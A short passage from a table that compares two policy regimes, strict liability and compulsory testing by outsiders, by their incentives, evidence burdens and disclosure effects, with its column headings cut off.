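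| Strict liability | Strong reward if victims can prove causation | Evidence of causation remains risky | No direct reward | Strong reward for harm the company can afford | Easier to win; may need insurance |
| Compulsory testing by outsiders | Required for known dangers | Outsiders keep their own copy | To officials, at least | Strong reward, because the result is known | Unchanged, with better evidence |
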